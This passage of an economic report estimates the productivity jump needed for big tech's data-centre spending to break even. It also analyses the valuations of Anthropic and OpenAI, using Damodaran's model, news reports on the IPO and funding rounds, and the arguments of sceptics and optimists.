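Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend and work out how much more productive AI must become for that spending to pay off, instead of assuming future profits. They use the investments of the five big data-centre builders, which they expect to total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. The largest part, $1,090 billion in 2027, is their own estimate, because none of the companies has issued a formal forecast for that year.

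Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where z is productivity and K is capital, such as chips and buildings. Firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the required return and depreciation. For AI, these are 15% and 25% a year. As a result, if productivity rises x-fold, firms want x times as much capital.

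The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that had worn out, they owned $620 billion of it. After an x-fold jump in productivity, they have to pay for three things over four years:

- $155 billion to replace what wears out in the first year
- 620 × (x − 1) to expand to the new level
- 155x in each of the next three years to replace a quarter of the larger stock

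Setting the total equal to $2,452 billion gives 1,085x = 2,917, so x is about 2.7.

This is the jump needed for the investment to break even, and it may not have happened. Wachter and Wachter note that managers may be caught up in a bubble, and that companies in a race may each build for a market share that they can't all win. To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation for each company separately and get jumps ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company would still need a large jump even if it were the sole survivor.

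They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which produces three scenarios. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI productivity compared with before the boom | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
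| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

AI initially accounts for about 3% of output. In the moderate scenario the technology works and the economy grows, yet yearly investment ends up 60% below the 2027 estimate. Chip makers and builders could therefore face a bust even if productivity does jump.

The moderate scenario is the closest to what forecasters expect. Graylin cites a 2026 survey in which economists, AI industry staff, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts of about 2.5% growth a year through 2030. That is 0.8 percentage points above the usual official baseline of 1.7%, the same amount the moderate scenario adds.

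### A 4% chance each year

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the yearly probability of another jump after 2030. They apply the valuation formula without a hazard, so the dividend yield equals r − g. In May 2026 the S&P 500 index of large American companies traded at about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of 1.06%. Inflation-protected government bonds returned 2.7%, to which Wachter and Wachter add 5% for the risk of owning shares, making r about 8%. For the formula to hold, dividends must grow about 7% a year after inflation.

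They attribute that growth to occasional jumps in AI productivity. Each jump adds 169%, so the yearly probability p of a jump must satisfy 1.69p = 7%, which makes p about 4%.

The estimate is rough because a dividend yield leaves out the money companies return to shareholders by buying back shares. If the full payout were 3% of the share price, growth would be 5% and p would be 3%. The method also assigns the growth of the whole stock market to AI, which makes sense only in the very long run, once AI accounts for most of the economy.

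The model implies that investors should demand higher returns too, because possible jumps make shares riskier. In the limit where AI is nearly the whole economy, the extra return on shares rises by about 3 percentage points and the risk-free rate by half a point. If r rose from 10% to 13.5% in the invented market, a race survivor's value would fall from $123 billion to $96 billion. In the moderate scenario, required returns barely change.

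### Why developers may not get the value

The five companies mainly own data centres. Alphabet and Meta also develop frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the study only as customers. Amazon's estimated $285 billion investment in 2027 is based partly on their promises to buy computing power. If the two developers can't pay, some of the evidence for a productivity jump disappears.

The calculation also assumes that investments just break even, so the AI sector's yearly output could grow 2.7-fold in the model, from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion, without anyone earning more than the required return. OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $131 billion a year at their latest pace, or 6% of the $2.3 trillion.

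Whether growth in the sector makes a developer more valuable depends on whether it brings in new firms. If customers' spending in the invented market doubles to $800 billion and entry is open, six firms share it and each earns $2.2 billion a year after fixed costs. At a 1% hazard, each is worth $28 billion, less than half as much as before, though part of the fall comes from rounding the number of firms. In Sutton's model, the number of firms stays at three, and each one's profit and value double.

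### The latest prices

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion from a private sale at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then reached $122.18 on 3 December, which valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion.

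CNA's figure counts only the shares outstanding, about 13.3 billion, while the fully diluted count is about 18 billion. Shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. At that price, Anthropic is worth $1.6 trillion based on shares outstanding and $2.2 trillion fully diluted.

OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company wanted at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI then sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion but scaled back as AI shares fell, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. By 6 November it had received the first $11 billion of a round that could reach $20 billion.

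In June, OpenAI announced a confidential filing for a share sale, as ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) reported. The company now expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026).

Prices for other developers are harder to isolate. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June at $1.75 trillion and raised $75 billion, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), but that price also covers rockets and satellites. Google and Meta have no separate price for their model businesses. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October, but that amount doesn't give a valuation unless the size of the stake is also known.

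### One estimate of Anthropic's value

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published a valuation of Anthropic two days after the company filed its prospectus. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) distinguishes valuing a company from pricing it. Damodaran had predicted that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI using measures such as annualised revenue, without working out what future profits are worth.

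His estimate assumes a market split between cheap models, with margins of about 10%, and frontier models, with margins of about 40% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). With three quarters of its sales in frontier models, Anthropic would earn a margin of 32.5%, which he lowers to 27.5% to account for regulation.

Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports a base case that values Anthropic's shares at $1.475 trillion, assuming revenue of $1 trillion in 2036 and a required return of 9.74%. With revenue of $1.5 trillion, a 40% margin and a lower required return, the shares are worth $4.04 trillion. With revenue of $200 billion and margins close to those of cheap models, their value is minus $373 billion, and the company fails.

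Shareholders can't lose more than they paid, so the worst case is worth zero to them. With invented weights of 50% on the base case, 20% on the best and 30% on the worst, the average is about $1.43 trillion if the worst case keeps its negative value and $1.55 trillion if it is counted as zero.

The basic formula gives a result similar to his base case. A profit of $275 billion in 2036, growing at 3%, is worth $4.1 trillion in that year and about $1.6 trillion today. The estimate is far more sensitive to hazard. A hazard of 5% a year would cut the $1.6 trillion to about $0.6 trillion, because the company has to survive ten years before it earns those profits.

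Damodaran later lowered his estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, to allow for higher computing costs and more regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The market price on 3 December was 57% higher. He treats Anthropic's computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. Adding that to the value of the shares, and ignoring cash, the whole business would be worth $1.85 trillion. The debt makes the shares riskier, because a 20% fall in the value of the business would reduce the value of the shares by 27%.

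### What the prices require

The formula also gives the earnings needed to justify a valuation. With a required return of 10%, growth of 3% and a hazard of 1%, a company must earn 8% of its valuation each year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

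| Developer | Valuation | Profit needed now | As a share of current revenue | Revenue needed in 2036 at a 27.5% margin | Margin needed in 2036 on $1 trillion of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, shares outstanding | $1.6 trillion | $128 billion | 158% | $1.3 trillion | 36% |
| Anthropic, fully diluted | $2.2 trillion | $176 billion | 217% | $1.8 trillion | 50% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $100 billion | 200% | $1.0 trillion | 28% |

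Today's revenue could not justify either company's price, even if serving customers and doing research cost nothing. The last two columns assume that owners receive nothing before 2036, so the company's value has to grow 11% a year until then to cover the required return and the hazard. They exclude tax, which would raise the requirements.

To reach $1.3 trillion in ten years, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 32% a year and OpenAI's 35% a year. Both companies have grown much faster than that recently, but few companies keep up such rates once they are this large. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in October and November, which left it nearly 20% below its target.

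The revenue needed depends heavily on the hazard. At the 5% used for the race, Anthropic would need $2.8 trillion of revenue in 2036, based on the shares outstanding, and OpenAI $2.2 trillion. An investor who expects a dangerous race and still pays these prices must expect much higher sales or margins than Damodaran does.

### Why private prices mislead

OpenAI's most recent completed round valued the company at $730 billion before the $122 billion of new money and $852 billion after it. Reports of the round give either figure.

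Private investors often receive shares with better terms than employees and founders get. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 10% of a developer, with a right to get its money back before anyone else is paid. The reported valuation is $10 billion. If the developer is equally likely to end up worth $2 billion or $10 billion, the investor gets $1 billion either way, but the company is worth only $6 billion on average.

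Rights can also make ordinary shares worth less. Damodaran objects to Anthropic's founder share, which gives its founders voting control. He said on a podcast that the governance structure was "one designed in hell for shareholders".

**Small stakes.** OpenAI's $20 billion round would buy only 1.6% of the company. A few enthusiastic investors set that price, while doubters have no shares to sell. A stock market lets doubters sell, but the price still comes from trading in a small part of the company. Anthropic's public offering covered about 7% of its outstanding shares, and the price rose 65% from its low to its high in eight days. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will also have to buy the shares when Anthropic joins the index on 21 December, whatever they think of its profits.

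A private company's valuation also changes only when it raises money. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell as much as 10% in Tokyo after news of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. OpenAI's valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion.

**Circular investment.** Nvidia committed $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion to OpenAI's February round, and both sell to OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI spent Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips that it would not otherwise have bought. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would earn $22.5 billion in gross profit, so it would break even if its stake were worth only $7.5 billion. A supplier can therefore accept a valuation that an ordinary investor would refuse.

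Gains on stakes in private AI companies provided nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026, according to Graylin.

### Sceptics and optimists

The most extreme public estimate comes from Ludovic Phalippou, who studies private-market valuation. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) values the company at under $1 billion and offers no model for the figure. Phalippou argues that forecasts of Anthropic's distant profits are guesswork, so the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. He suggests that whether an analyst arrives at $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on assuming permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. In the simple version of Damodaran's base case, that change raises the valuation by only about 8%. Revenue and margins matter much more, which supports Phalippou's broader argument.

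Among the optimists, Peter Singlehurst told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". He runs the private-company team at Baillie Gifford, which invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before it listed. Analysts at the investment bank Baird set a price target of $125 for the shares. Morningstar points to gross margins of around 80% on answering requests with frontier models, and argues that investors should judge these separately from training costs.

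| Question | Optimists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the gains? | Singlehurst: whoever is at the frontier | Graylin: the companies that use AI, then their customers |
| Will customers pay for the best model? | Morningstar: yes, the premium will last | Graylin: cheap models that are good enough will take most of the market |
| What do falling prices do? | Morningstar: usage grows faster than prices fall, and serving costs fall too | Graylin: demand eventually levels off, however cheap AI becomes |
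| Can anyone value these companies now? | Damodaran: yes, with stated assumptions and a wide range | Phalippou: no |

Some insiders partly agree with both views. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said "We're in a bubble" the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. He still saw a credible path to a healthy business for model makers, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

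OpenAI's recent sales give some support to each side. They surged after it released GPT-6 in September, so customers will pay for a better model. They stalled after GPT-6.2 had a weak debut, so a developer can lose that advantage within weeks. For the owner of a single company, the risk of losing its place at the frontier acts like a higher discount rate. If a race survivor in the invented market has an extra 10% chance each year of losing its place to a newcomer, it is worth 14.8/0.22 = $67 billion instead of $123 billion. An investor who also owned the newcomer would recover much of the difference.
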